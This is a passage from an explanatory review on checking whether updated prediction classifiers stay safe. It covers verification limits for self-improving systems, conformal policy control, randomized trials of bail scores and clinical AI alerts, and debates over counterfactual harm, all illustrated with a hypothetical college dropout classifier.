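### Does a finite budget stop progress?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that this cost is unavoidable for any test that sorts updates into safe and unsafe. If good and bad updates overlap in whatever the test measures, then lowering the chance of accepting a bad one also lowers the chance of accepting a good one. Suppose a test gives each update a score, the scores of good and bad updates both follow bell curves, and the averages are s standard deviations apart. With a total error budget B spread over N updates, the expected number of good ones accepted is at most

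N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. This assumes that all N updates are good. With s at 1 and the college's budget of 5% for twelve updates, the formula gives 0.6 accepted updates. At 5% for each update, it would be 3.1. With a budget of 1 and a million updates, it is only 87.

Scrivens also proves that if the error rates shrink like 1/n² or any similar power, the total number of good updates accepted stays finite, even over an endless series. The paper acknowledges exceptions for schedules that shrink more slowly, but the limit for any fixed number of updates still applies to them.

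The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on s staying fixed. That assumption is reasonable if the test only checks a few features of the updated model, but less so if it measures the update's effects on people, because s then grows with the square root of the sample size. In the example with a million updates, about 23 times as much data per update would raise s from 1 to 4.75, and the test would accept half of all good updates, or 500,000. So for a college, the limit depends on how much data it can collect. The limit becomes more serious as the classifier improves, because later gains are usually smaller and so take more data to detect.

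Scrivens recommends proving that an updated model is safe instead of testing it. If a model is safe by a known margin, and there is a known limit on how fast its behaviour changes with its settings, then every model with sufficiently similar settings must also be safe. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, all 50 sampled changes within the calculated distance were safe, meaning that they did not make the model much worse at predicting text. The test used an estimate of the limit on how fast behaviour changes.

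The college can use a simple version of this idea, which requires no test data. If an update changes no student's chance of a flag by more than one percentage point, the dropout rate can't change by more than one point either, provided that a flag has the same effect whichever classifier makes it. But the college has to compare every update with the original classifier, or the changes will add up. This also means that it can lower dropout by at most one point, however many updates it accepts. Scrivens counts accepted updates, which is a poor measure of how much they improve anything.

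### Limiting how far an update can move

Data can show whether it is safe to move further. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a trusted policy that already meets the limit and a new one that may not. A policy here is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, such as the college's classifier. Instead of accepting or rejecting the new policy, they mix it with the trusted one:

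mixed probability ∝ min(π(x, ŷ), c × β(x, ŷ)).

As before, β is the old classifier and π is the new one. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1 for each student. The cap c controls how far the mixture can move from the old classifier.

Suppose a new classifier predicts exam failure better because it flags 10% of type A students and 90% of type B students, whom tutoring hurts. The college will accept a dropout rate of up to 28%.

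| Cap c | Type A flagged | Type B flagged | Dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (old classifier) | 60% | 40% | 26% |
| 0.29 | 47% | 53% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 67% | 30% |
| 2.25 (new classifier) | 10% | 90% | 33.5% |

The method starts with the smallest cap and raises it step by step. At each step, it estimates the dropout rate by importance weighting, adding one imaginary student with the worst outcome and the largest possible weight. It stops at the last cap before the estimate exceeds the limit. With unlimited data, it would choose a cap of about 0.29 in this example.

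The guarantee is that

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where α is the limit and B is now the largest possible loss. The number ε measures stability: it is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one record in the log is replaced. If ε were 2%, the college's bound would be 29.4%. The theorem doesn't supply a value for ε, so the college would have to estimate it.

This guarantee applies to the average over many possible logs, whereas THEIA limits how often a bad classifier is accepted. One advantage is that averages don't accumulate over updates as failure probabilities do. If each of twelve updates meets the bound, so does their average, though the classifier chosen in a particular year may do worse.

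Prinster and colleagues tested the method on three datasets where a learner chooses which examples to study next and should avoid forbidden ones. The method kept violations at the chosen limit of 20%, and in some cases the learner was more accurate than without the limit. In another test, a small language model searched for sequences with properties like those of useful biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Limits above 60% slightly improved the search, because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such loose limits are reasonable when a failure wastes only one computer evaluation, but these results don't show much about how much improvement is possible under the tight limits that students or patients need.

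The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of people stays the same, so type B students who give type A answers could invalidate it. Prinster and colleagues recommend recalibrating when the population shifts. For the college, recalibrating means waiting about two years for new dropout records.

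## What have trials of prediction tools found, and do results carry over to new versions?

The methods described so far use records from one classifier to predict the effects of another. An institution can also measure a tool's effects directly, by choosing at random which people, court hearings or hospitals get it and comparing outcomes with and without it. Nobody has to receive a random prediction in such a trial, because only access to the tool is randomized. The comparison also reflects how staff use the predictions, including whether they ignore them.

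This table lists five field studies. The first four are randomised trials, and the last uses a cut-off.

| Tool | Comparison | Size | Effect on decisions | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score for pretrial release, Wisconsin | Hearings with and without the score | 1,891 cases in the first year | Modest shift towards the score's recommendations | None found |
| Software that reads heart scans, UK | Patients with and without the software | 2,341 patients | 49 referrals with it, 36 without | Too few referrals to tell |
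| Antibiotic prompts, US | Hospitals with and without prompts | 59 hospitals, 96,451 patients | 28% less use of the drugs in question | No sign of harm |
| Alerts from AI-read ECGs, Taiwan | Patients with and without alerts | 15,965 patients | More intensive care for high-risk patients | Deaths within 90 days 3.6% instead of 4.3% |
| School dropout warnings, Wisconsin | Students on either side of a cut-off | Over 200,000 students | Not measured | Graduation up 5%, but possibly no effect |

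### A risk score that changed decisions but not outcomes

The pretrial experiment tested the Public Safety Assessment, the Dane County points system described earlier. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into.

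*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among people who scored five out of six for risk of a new crime, judges released 45% without cash bail when they had the score and 58% when they did not. But new criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

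Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the score predicted poorly, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people, in which case even a perfect score could have done little good.

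By a rough calculation, the score could have changed very few outcomes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first year's cases and found that judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 6 percentage points more often. If the score changed 6% of decisions, and the outcome depended on the decision for 5% of people, the score could have changed the outcome in about 3 cases per 1,000. A trial would need about 340,000 cases in each group to detect a difference that small.

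The same paper asks whether the score at least helped judges to tell who needed bail. This is hard to measure, because nobody sees what people held to cash bail would have done without it. Random assignment gets around the problem. A judge makes an error by releasing someone who then misses court, or by requiring bail from someone who would have attended anyway. The unseen second kind equals everyone who would have attended minus those whom the judge released and who did attend. The share of people who would have attended is the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels:

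change in error rate = change in (released and missed court) − change in (released and attended).

With Imai and colleagues' published counts, this gives (23.31% − 23.12%) − (51.05% − 51.64%), or 0.8 percentage points more errors with the score. The standard error is nearly 4 points, so there is no sign that the score helped or hurt. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mostly because it would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it.

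Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed the research on such tools and similarly concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Accurate software and too few referrals

The UK trial, PROTEUS, tested software that reads stress echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart under strain). The software had done well on past scans. The systematic review *Machine learning in cardiac stress test interpretation* reports that it detected 84% of severe cases, correctly cleared 93% of the other patients, and reached an AUC of 0.93 in a separate study.

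The trial instead measured whether doctors referred the right patients for angiography, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports an AUC for these referrals of 0.63 with the software and 0.55 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.22 to 0.39, so the software might have helped a great deal or done considerable harm. The researchers aimed to show that the software was at least not much worse than ordinary practice, but they could not.

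Clinical Trials Arena reports that 34 of the 49 referrals with the software were correct, compared with 27 of the 36 without it. Doctors who had the software referred seven more patients who needed the procedure and six more who did not. These numbers are too small to show whether the software caused the difference.

Ultromics, the company that makes the software, blames the low number of referrals. The researchers planned the trial using records from 2009 to 2020, when doctors referred about 15% of such patients. The company puts the rate during the trial at about 8%, although 85 referrals among the 2,213 patients who completed follow-up is about 4%. By either figure, practice had changed since the older records, and such changes are a risk for anyone who relies on logged data.

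### Prompts and alerts that made a difference

The antibiotic trial, INSPIRE, had a clearer result. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts meant to reduce the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics, which doctors often prescribe in case a patient has a drug-resistant infection. When a doctor ordered one, a model estimated the patient's risk of such an infection. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard drug, which the doctor could substitute with one click.

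Use of extended-spectrum antibiotics in the first three days fell by 28.4% relative to hospitals without prompts. Time until transfer to intensive care and length of stay did not differ significantly. In 2025, the NIH Collaboratory's *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* reported significant reductions for abdominal and skin infections too.

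The prompts probably worked partly because they appeared as the doctor was making a particular decision and offered an easy alternative. But hospitals with prompts also got extra education and feedback on their prescribing, so the trial does not show how much the predictions contributed. It also does not show that patients became healthier; that conclusion relies on other evidence that these drugs can cause resistant infections and other harm.

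Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, ran a trial of software that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying and warns doctors about high-risk patients. The risk of death within 90 days was about 17% lower in the group with alerts, with a confidence interval from 1% to 30%. The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also got more intensive care, as one would expect if the alerts were responsible.

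This trial is the best evidence here that a prediction tool can save lives. A systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found no other randomised trial that reported lower mortality as its main result. But the trial's confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Lin and colleagues do not fully know how the alerts reduced deaths, and many of them could profit from the software. The same hospitals treated both groups, so if intensive care was scarce, some patients in the alert group may have received care that would otherwise have gone to the other group. The trial would then overstate the benefit of using alerts for all patients.

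Another trial gave hospital doctors AI readings of electrocardiograms to help them find patients whose hearts pumped too weakly. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that 17.1% of patients with the readings and 17.3% of those without had a follow-up heart scan. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly either. These were secondary outcomes. If the readings led to no extra scans, there was little reason to expect fewer deaths.

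### Accurate warnings about school dropout

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that it predicts well. Nearly 97% of the students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

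The system assigns labels by applying cut-offs to a score, so Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below a cut-off. A higher-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The label may have helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harm. The result was similar among schools that actively used the system. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to help students effectively after a warning.

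Two earlier randomised trials of such systems were no more encouraging. In one, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change. The other followed 41 schools for two years and had similar results.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual predictions. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state, and information about a student's school and district predicted dropout nearly as well as the full model. They argue that choosing students by this information alone would raise graduation rates just as much. The argument depends on help working equally well for every student who is not already very likely to graduate. It would fail in the college, where tutoring helps one type of student and hurts the other.

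Comparing students just above and just below a cut-off also cannot measure the effect of the whole system. If counsellors took time away from students just below the cut-off to help those just above it, the comparison would count the first group's loss as well as the second group's gain as benefit. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) describes a related problem with scholarships for high-ranking pupils. Receiving a scholarship had a positive effect, but competing for it appeared to discourage some pupils. A policy can therefore do harm overall even when those just above the cut-off do better than those just below.

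### Trust as part of the effect

A trial tests one version of a model, and developers often update models before the results are in. Because users may trust one version more than another, Chen and Oberst treat a person's outcome as a function of three things besides chance:

outcome = f(features x, model output a, model performance m).

The performance m might be accuracy or the rate of false alarms. The model is deterministic, so x fixes the output a. Higher outcomes are better here. To predict the effect of a model that was not in the trial, Chen and Oberst make two main assumptions:

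- **Performance monotonicity.** If two models give a patient the same output, the patient does at least as well under the better-performing model.
- **Neutral actions.** One output, such as no alert, has the same effect whichever model gives it, because staff then act as they would without a model.

A trial with two models can refute both assumptions. Suppose some hospitals use a more accurate sepsis model and others a less accurate one. Researchers can run both models on every patient's records and find the patients for whom both would raise an alert. If these patients do worse in the hospitals with the more accurate model, by more than chance would explain, performance monotonicity is false. Researchers can also compare patients for whom neither model would raise an alert. If their survival differs between the two groups of hospitals, the absence of an alert is not neutral. For example,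 staff who trust a model might watch patients less closely when it raises no alert. Passing these tests doesn't prove the assumptions, since a future model may be unlike either of the two.

With the assumptions in place, researchers can work out a range for the new model one group of patients at a time:

1. If the new model gives no alert, use the outcomes of similar patients who got no alert in the trial.
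2. If it gives an alert, and a trialled model that performed no better also did, the outcomes under that model are a lower limit.
3. If a trialled model that performed at least as well gave an alert, the outcomes under that model are an upper limit.
4. Where the trial provides no limit, use the worst or best possible outcome.

Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can narrow this range without further assumptions. If a new model performs worse than every trialled one, the trial gives no lower limit for the people the new model flags. This applies to the college's candidate because it predicts exam failure less accurately than the old classifier.

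### The more accurate model with the smaller benefit

Chen and Oberst illustrate the method with a simulation of four equally large groups of patients. Group 1 has the highest risk of disease, 90%, but doctors already watch these patients, so an alert raises their survival by only about 10 percentage points. Groups 2, 3 and 4 have risks of 70%, 60% and 50%, and an alert raises their survival by at least 50 points. The trial compares using no model with using a model that alerts for group 2 and a model that alerts for groups 3 and 4. The last column shows what we could learn about two new models from unlimited data from this trial.

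| Model | Alerts for | Accuracy | Survival | Range from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | nobody | – | 30% | in the trial |
| First trialled model | group 2 | 42.5% | 44% | in the trial |
| Second trialled model | groups 3 and 4 | 37.5% | 57% | in the trial |
| New model A | groups 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | 71% | 70% to 83% |
| New model B | groups 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 48% | 36% to 63% |

Model B is much more accurate, but far more patients survive under model A. The trial establishes this even though it included neither model, because A's lowest possible survival is above B's highest. B's range is wide because nobody in group 1 got an alert in the trial. The alerts in the simulation are extremely effective, so a real trial would rarely show such a clear difference between two models.

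Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in a trial. Models that disagree about many patients cover more of what a future version might do, but testing the assumptions requires patients on whom the models agree. The two models trialled here never alert for the same group, so the trial could not check whether more accurate alerts work better. Adding a model that alerts for everyone would not help, because staff would soon ignore it and researchers would learn little about alerts that staff trust.

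### Assuming that correct predictions do no harm

The range is often too wide to be useful if the new model flags people whom no trialled model flagged. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) narrows this range by using the true labels and assuming that a person does at least as well after a correct prediction as after a wrong one.

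Suppose a new model would warn the judge about a defendant who got no alert in the trial. If the defendant would miss court without bail, the warning is correct, so the outcome should be no worse than it was without an alert. If he would attend, the warning is wrong, so the outcome should be no better. The outcome seen in the trial therefore replaces the worst imaginable outcome as one end of the range in the first case, and the best imaginable outcome in the second.

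Zhang and colleagues also change the assumption about trust. If doctors or judges rely more on a better model, its correct predictions should help more, but its mistakes should also do more harm. They measure performance separately for different kinds of people, because users may learn which people a model predicts poorly for.

The comparison of the two methods used the features and risk scores of defendants in Dane County, with simulated judges and outcomes. The outcome was a score from 0 to 1 that was higher if the defendant attended court, with a small deduction for bail.

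| New model | Data | Width of range, Chen and Oberst | Width of range, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score, alerts for many more people | Trial with one model | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| New score, same threshold | Trial with one model | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Alerts for high scores only | Records from before any model | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Alerts for most people | Records from before any model | 0.80 | 0.45 |
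| Alerts for high scores only, some labels missing | Records from before any model | 0.28 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the share of people with alerts rises from 28% to 80%. The older method must allow for any outcome among the additional 52% of people, which accounts for most of the width of its range. The new ranges contained the true value in all five cases, but even the narrowest is 12 points wide, while the ECG alerts reduced deaths by 0.7 points. A range that wide could rule out a very large harm but could not confirm a benefit as small as those of real tools.

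The assumption can also be false. In the college, a classifier that flags a type B student who later fails the mid-term is correct, but the flag makes that student more likely to drop out because tutoring is the wrong response. A trial could reveal this if one model flagged such students and another did not. Zhang and colleagues propose such a test, which compares people about whom one trialled model was right and another was wrong.

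Bail may be another counterexample. If Griffin and colleagues are right that it deters only about 5% of arrested people, most defendants who would miss court will miss it with or without bail. In that case, a correct warning that leads to bail usually adds a burden without preventing the missed court date.

The method also requires that predictions do not change the true label, and it works best when researchers can learn everyone's label. It therefore suits diagnosis, where a later test can show whether a patient had pneumonia. It can't be used for self-fulfilling predictions, such as the survival predictions that kept cancer patients from getting radiotherapy.

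### Records without a trial

Many institutions have only ordinary records of a tool in use. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, argue that researchers should first specify what "using the model" means. Their framework separates three steps between a recommendation and its effect on a patient:

- **Model use:** the recommendation enters the clinician's decision.
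- **Adherence:** the clinician's intended treatment matches the recommendation.
- **Execution:** the patient receives the intended treatment.

Suppose 70% of flagged students at a college attend tutoring. Advisers may have arranged it for every flagged student, and 30% didn't turn up. Or they may have arranged it for only 70%, all of whom came. The attendance records are the same in both cases, but in the first the college needs to make tutoring easier to attend, while in the second it needs to find out why advisers reject the flags.

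Even the rate at each step is not enough to predict the effect. Yang and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of patients and a model that recommends treatment for everyone. Treatment cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in one group and does nothing in the other. If doctors follow the recommendation for 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, overall adherence is 70%. Reversing the two figures leaves adherence at 70% but raises the overall risk by 4 percentage points.

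Treatment records can also make a model look more influential than it is. In Dane County, judges who saw the recommendation made the same decision in about 75% of cases, compared with 70% for judges who did not see it. Without the trial's comparison group, the 75% might look like strong adherence.

The framework distinguishes three kinds of records. In the first, the model was never in use, so researchers can reconstruct its recommendations but not how clinicians would have responded. In the second, the model was in use and the records show when clinicians considered its output. A log showing only that a recommendation appeared on a screen is not enough. In the third, the model was in use but nobody recorded when. Yang and colleagues do not claim that any of these records are enough to identify a model's effect, which still requires causal assumptions, such as no hidden confounding, or bounds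 on how far those assumptions fail. In practice, the framework is mainly useful for showing an institution what to record: whether staff considered the prediction, what they intended to do, and what then happened.

### Is a trial worth the cost?

Trials are slow. Dane County began randomising cases in mid-2017, and the final report came out in January 2024. Nobody could run a trial that long for every update. Trials can also withhold a tool that works from the control group. If the effect of the ECG alerts is real, they would have saved about seven in every thousand patients in that trial's control group. But before the trial nobody knew whether the alerts worked, and other plausible tools have had no measurable effect.

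Ethics boards sometimes waive the requirement for each patient's consent. They did so for INSPIRE, where doctors could override every prompt. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a systematic review, reports that researchers obtained consent in the trial of ECG mortality alerts, but a board waived it in a 43,234-patient trial of heart attack alerts. The heart attack alerts cut the typical time until doctors reopened a blocked artery from 96 to 82 minutes.

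Testing a candidate classifier on an existing log takes far fewer students than a new trial and no further follow-up. Suppose the college wants an 80% chance of confirming that its candidate lowers dropout, with a 5% risk of approving one that makes no difference. A trial that randomly assigns students to the old classifier or the candidate would need about 2,200 students and two years of follow-up. A test on the existing log would need only about 330 students in the test part, whose results are already known.

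The log has this advantage only if a flag from the candidate has the same effect as a flag from the old classifier. In the earlier example, advisers ignored most of the candidate's flags, and the log's estimate of the dropout rate was about five percentage points too low. A trial would measure the effect of the flags as advisers used them. When a mistake could lead to someone's death or loss of liberty, the log is therefore better suited to choosing which candidate to put in a trial than to replacing the trial.

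The college could also check the weakest assumption without waiting two years. It could randomly assign each adviser to the old classifier or the candidate for one term, then compare how often the two groups of advisers arrange tutoring for flagged students of the same type. If advisers decided independently about each student, about 200 flagged students in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in the tutoring rate from 90% to 80%. Because one adviser's decisions tend to be alike, the college would need more students, spread over many advisers. One term might also be too short for advisers to discover that the candidate predicts exam failure less accurately, so the college would have to keep recording their responses after the switch.

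## What does a statistical guarantee promise, and to whom?

Suppose THEIA, run with a failure tolerance δ of 5%, returns a classifier to the college. The 5% means that at most one in 20 identical colleges, each with its own log, would get a classifier that breaks the limit on dropout. It does not mean that 95% of students are safe from harm, or that this classifier has a 95% chance of being within the limit.

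### When the algorithm rarely returns anything

That one in 20 is a share of all the colleges, including those that got No Solution Found, which Weber and colleagues count as a success. A college that did receive a classifier has more reason to ask about the colleges in the same position:

Pr(breaks the limit, given that one was returned) ≤ δ / Pr(a classifier is returned).

| How often the algorithm returns a classifier | Largest possible share of returned classifiers that break the limit, with δ at 5% |
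|---|---|
| Always | 5% |
| 64% of logs | 8% |
| 20% of logs | 25% |
| 5% of logs | 100% |

The case in the last row would occur if, for example, the college set its limit at 19%. Every classifier would exceed that limit, because the lowest dropout rate possible from type alone is 20%. Any classifier THEIA returned would be a failure, but THEIA would meet its guarantee as long as it returned one for no more than 5% of logs.

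In the foster-care experiment, δ was 10% for each limit, and with an eighth of the data THEIA returned a classifier 90% of the time. The guarantee therefore allowed up to 11% of the returned classifiers to break a given limit, though none did. With the smallest logs, THEIA returned hardly any classifiers, so the guarantee alone barely restricted what share of them could break a given limit.

A college runs the algorithm once, so it never sees how often the algorithm would return a classifier. But it can work out beforehand how often a good candidate would pass the test, as medical researchers do when they plan a trial. If a good candidate would pass 20% of the time, a pass is weaker evidence than it would be from a larger test.

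### The probability for one classifier

The college probably wants to know how likely it is that this classifier breaks the limit, given this log. Answering this Bayesian question requires a prior, which is a judgment of how likely the classifier was to be harmful before anyone saw the test data.

The table shows why the prior matters. In it, a thousand colleges each test one candidate. Good candidates pass 80% of the time, and harmful ones pass 5% of the time, the most that δ allows.

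| Harmful candidates before the test | Harmful ones that pass | Good ones that pass | Share of passes that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 720 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 25 | 400 | 6% |
| 900 | 45 | 80 | 36% |

If most new classifiers are bad, passing a test at the 5% level is not very reassuring. The 5% is a worst-case rate, since clearly harmful classifiers pass much less often, and so do borderline ones if the college uses a conservative bound such as Hoeffding's.

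THEIA's guarantee needs no prior, which is its main advantage here. A college keen to replace its classifier could easily convince itself that an optimistic prior is justified, which would make the Bayesian probability optimistic too. But anyone who reads "95% confidence" as a 95% chance that the classifier is safe has implicitly assumed a prior.

### One log or the average of many

Some methods instead give guarantees that hold on average over the logs that could have been collected. The best-known example is conformal prediction, which uses labelled calibration cases to turn a model's single prediction into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Statisticians call this guarantee marginal because the 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over people.

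*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an exact formula for how much coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right label, varies between calibration sets. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, coverage falls below 90% for about 45% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 5.5%. An institution has only one calibration set and cannot tell whether its coverage is below the target.

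*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes the stronger alternative. The user chooses α and δ, and the prediction sets must reach the target coverage of 1 − α for at least a share 1 − δ of possible training sets. People often call this a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, and THEIA's guarantee has the same form.

Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. If 85% of colleges ended up with a dropout rate of 27% and the rest with 20%, the average would be just under 26%, so a marginal guarantee of 26% would hold even though most colleges exceeded 26%. A high-probability guarantee rules that out, but it would still hold if the remaining 5% of cases all had the worst possible rate of 35%.

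Getting the stronger guarantee usually means giving up some performance. Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical answers written by a language model, deleting doubtful claims so that no more than a chosen share of the remaining ones were false. Their method, which has a marginal guarantee, kept at least as many true claims as a method with a high-probability guarantee, and often many more. They regard a marginal guarantee as natural for deciding whether a policy is safe across a population, but as less informative about a particular decision for a particular person.

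I'd expect a ministry that oversees hundreds of colleges to agree, because it experiences something close to the average.

A single college doesn't. It gets one log and one classifier, and its students gain nothing from the luck of students elsewhere.

Even a guarantee for one log averages over people. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) uses tools such as Markov's inequality to work out how much we can infer from an average about people with particular features. If prediction sets miss the right label for 10% of people overall, at most a fifth of people can have features for which the sets miss half the time or more, but the inequality doesn't identify those people. Similarly, a dropout rate of 26% could mean that every student has a 26% chance of dropping out, or that about a quarter are certain to.

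### Harm that an average can hide

Limits for each group and limits on the worst outcomes both help. But the students who fare worst under a classifier might have fared just as badly without it. To tell whether the classifier made them worse off, we have to compare each student's outcome with what would have happened to that student without it.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) illustrate the difference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But the first treatment kills no one, while with the second, about 10% of patients die who would have lived without it.

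They define the harm of an action as the expected loss compared with a default action, such as no treatment, counting only the cases where the person would have been better off under the default. Benefit is the reverse, and

change in the average = benefit − harm.

An institution that cares only about the average is indifferent to adding equal amounts of benefit and harm. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract an extra penalty of λ times the harm. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%. These figures depend on assumptions about how the same patient would have done without the drug, which no trial can check.

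The college has this problem even with type A students, who benefit greatly from tutoring. Flagging them cuts their dropout rate from 30% to 10%. The table shows two situations that would produce those rates.

| Type A students who would | If flagging harms nobody | If flagging harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| stay either way | 70% | 60% |
| stay only if flagged | 20% | 30% |
| drop out only if flagged | 0% | 10% |
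| drop out either way | 10% | 0% |

So up to 10% of type A students might drop out only because the college flagged them. Even a perfect trial with a million students would not narrow this range, because it would measure only the two dropout rates.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that this is the normal situation. Where a change alters what people get, data can fix the fraction it harms only if, among people with the same features, the outcome under one of the options is certain. Otherwise, for a change from flagging nobody to flagging everybody, the fraction lies between

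- the average of max(0, rise in dropout), and
- the average of min(share who stay if not flagged, share who drop out if flagged),

where both averages run over groups of people with the same features. These are the tightest possible bounds.

Recording more features can narrow the range. Suppose a tenth of type A students work in the evenings, and tutoring raises their dropout rate from 30% to 50%. Then at least 2% of type A students drop out because of a flag, although the upper bound is still 10%.

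Kallus applied the bounds to a trial of job counselling in France. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly increased the share who found work within six months. The data were compatible with nobody being harmed when the analysis ignored people's recorded features. When it included them, the lower bound on the share harmed was above zero even after allowing for chance, so the change must have harmed some people.

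The lower bound comes entirely from groups whose average outcome gets worse. In the example, that group is the students who work in the evenings, and a separate limit for them would have caught the problem. So for yes-or-no outcomes, limits on group averages can already cover all the harm that anyone can prove from such data. The counterfactual definition adds harm that might exist but that nobody can prove.

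### Should possible harm count?

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn argue that this is the wrong question and call decisions based on it "dangerously misguided". In their example, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it, so the share it harms could be anywhere from 0% to 21%. Whatever that share is, treating everyone produces the most recoveries. Any rule that uses the same information about patients but departs from the average effects will produce fewer.

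The same is true at the college. At worst, flagging type A students helps 30% of them and harms 10%. A college that counted each harmed student as more than three helped ones would therefore stop flagging them. Out of every thousand type A students, 300 would then drop out instead of 100, even though flagging may harm none of them.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, add several objections:

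- Giving extra weight to harm treats a death caused by treating someone as worse than a death caused by not treating them.
- No patient ever learns whether a treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody can check afterwards how well a policy did.
- Because the data give only a range, the analyst has to choose how to act on it (for instance, by assuming the worst), and different choices lead to different decisions.

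They also note that when two treatments have equal average results, doctors may choose either without falling below the accepted standard of care, even if each treatment harms some patients whom the other would have saved. If harm and benefit count equally, the counterfactual approach reduces to comparing average effects.

Mueller and Pearl objected to the idea that a rational decision-maker could do without counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that, in uncontroversial settings, approaches with and without counterfactuals always agree on whether something is harmful. If so, the dispute matters only where people already disagree about how much more a harm should count than a benefit.

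The newest objection is about consistency. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
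| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Suppose a hospital switches treatments whenever the change helps at least as many patients as it harms. It would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong antibiotics to weak ones, because at least half of patients do better with each switch. But at least two-thirds of patients do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

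This can't happen with a yes-or-no outcome such as dropout, because the change in the average then depends only on the number helped minus the number harmed. It also can't happen if the hospital scores every option against the same default, as Richens and colleagues do. The danger arises when each update in a series uses the previous version as its baseline.

Random flags cause another problem. Suppose the college replaces its classifier with an exact copy that draws new flags. Some type A students lose a flag and some type B students gain one. At least 3.6% of all students drop out who would have stayed under the original draw, and at least as many stay who would have dropped out. It would be odd to call the copy harmful, since it doesn't change any student's chances.

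I think these objections are decisive against using counterfactual harm as the main limit on a classifier, but the question is still worth asking. Richens and colleagues prove that for any objective based only on outcomes, circumstances could change so that pursuing it causes needless harm, meaning that another action would do at least as well on average and harm fewer people. This won't trouble someone who rejects their definition of harm. But if two classifiers have the same average effects and there is good reason to think that one harms fewer people, we can choose that one without making the average worse. Kallus's upper bound is also worth reporting, because readers can easily mistake "better on average" for "better for everyone".

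### Compared with what?

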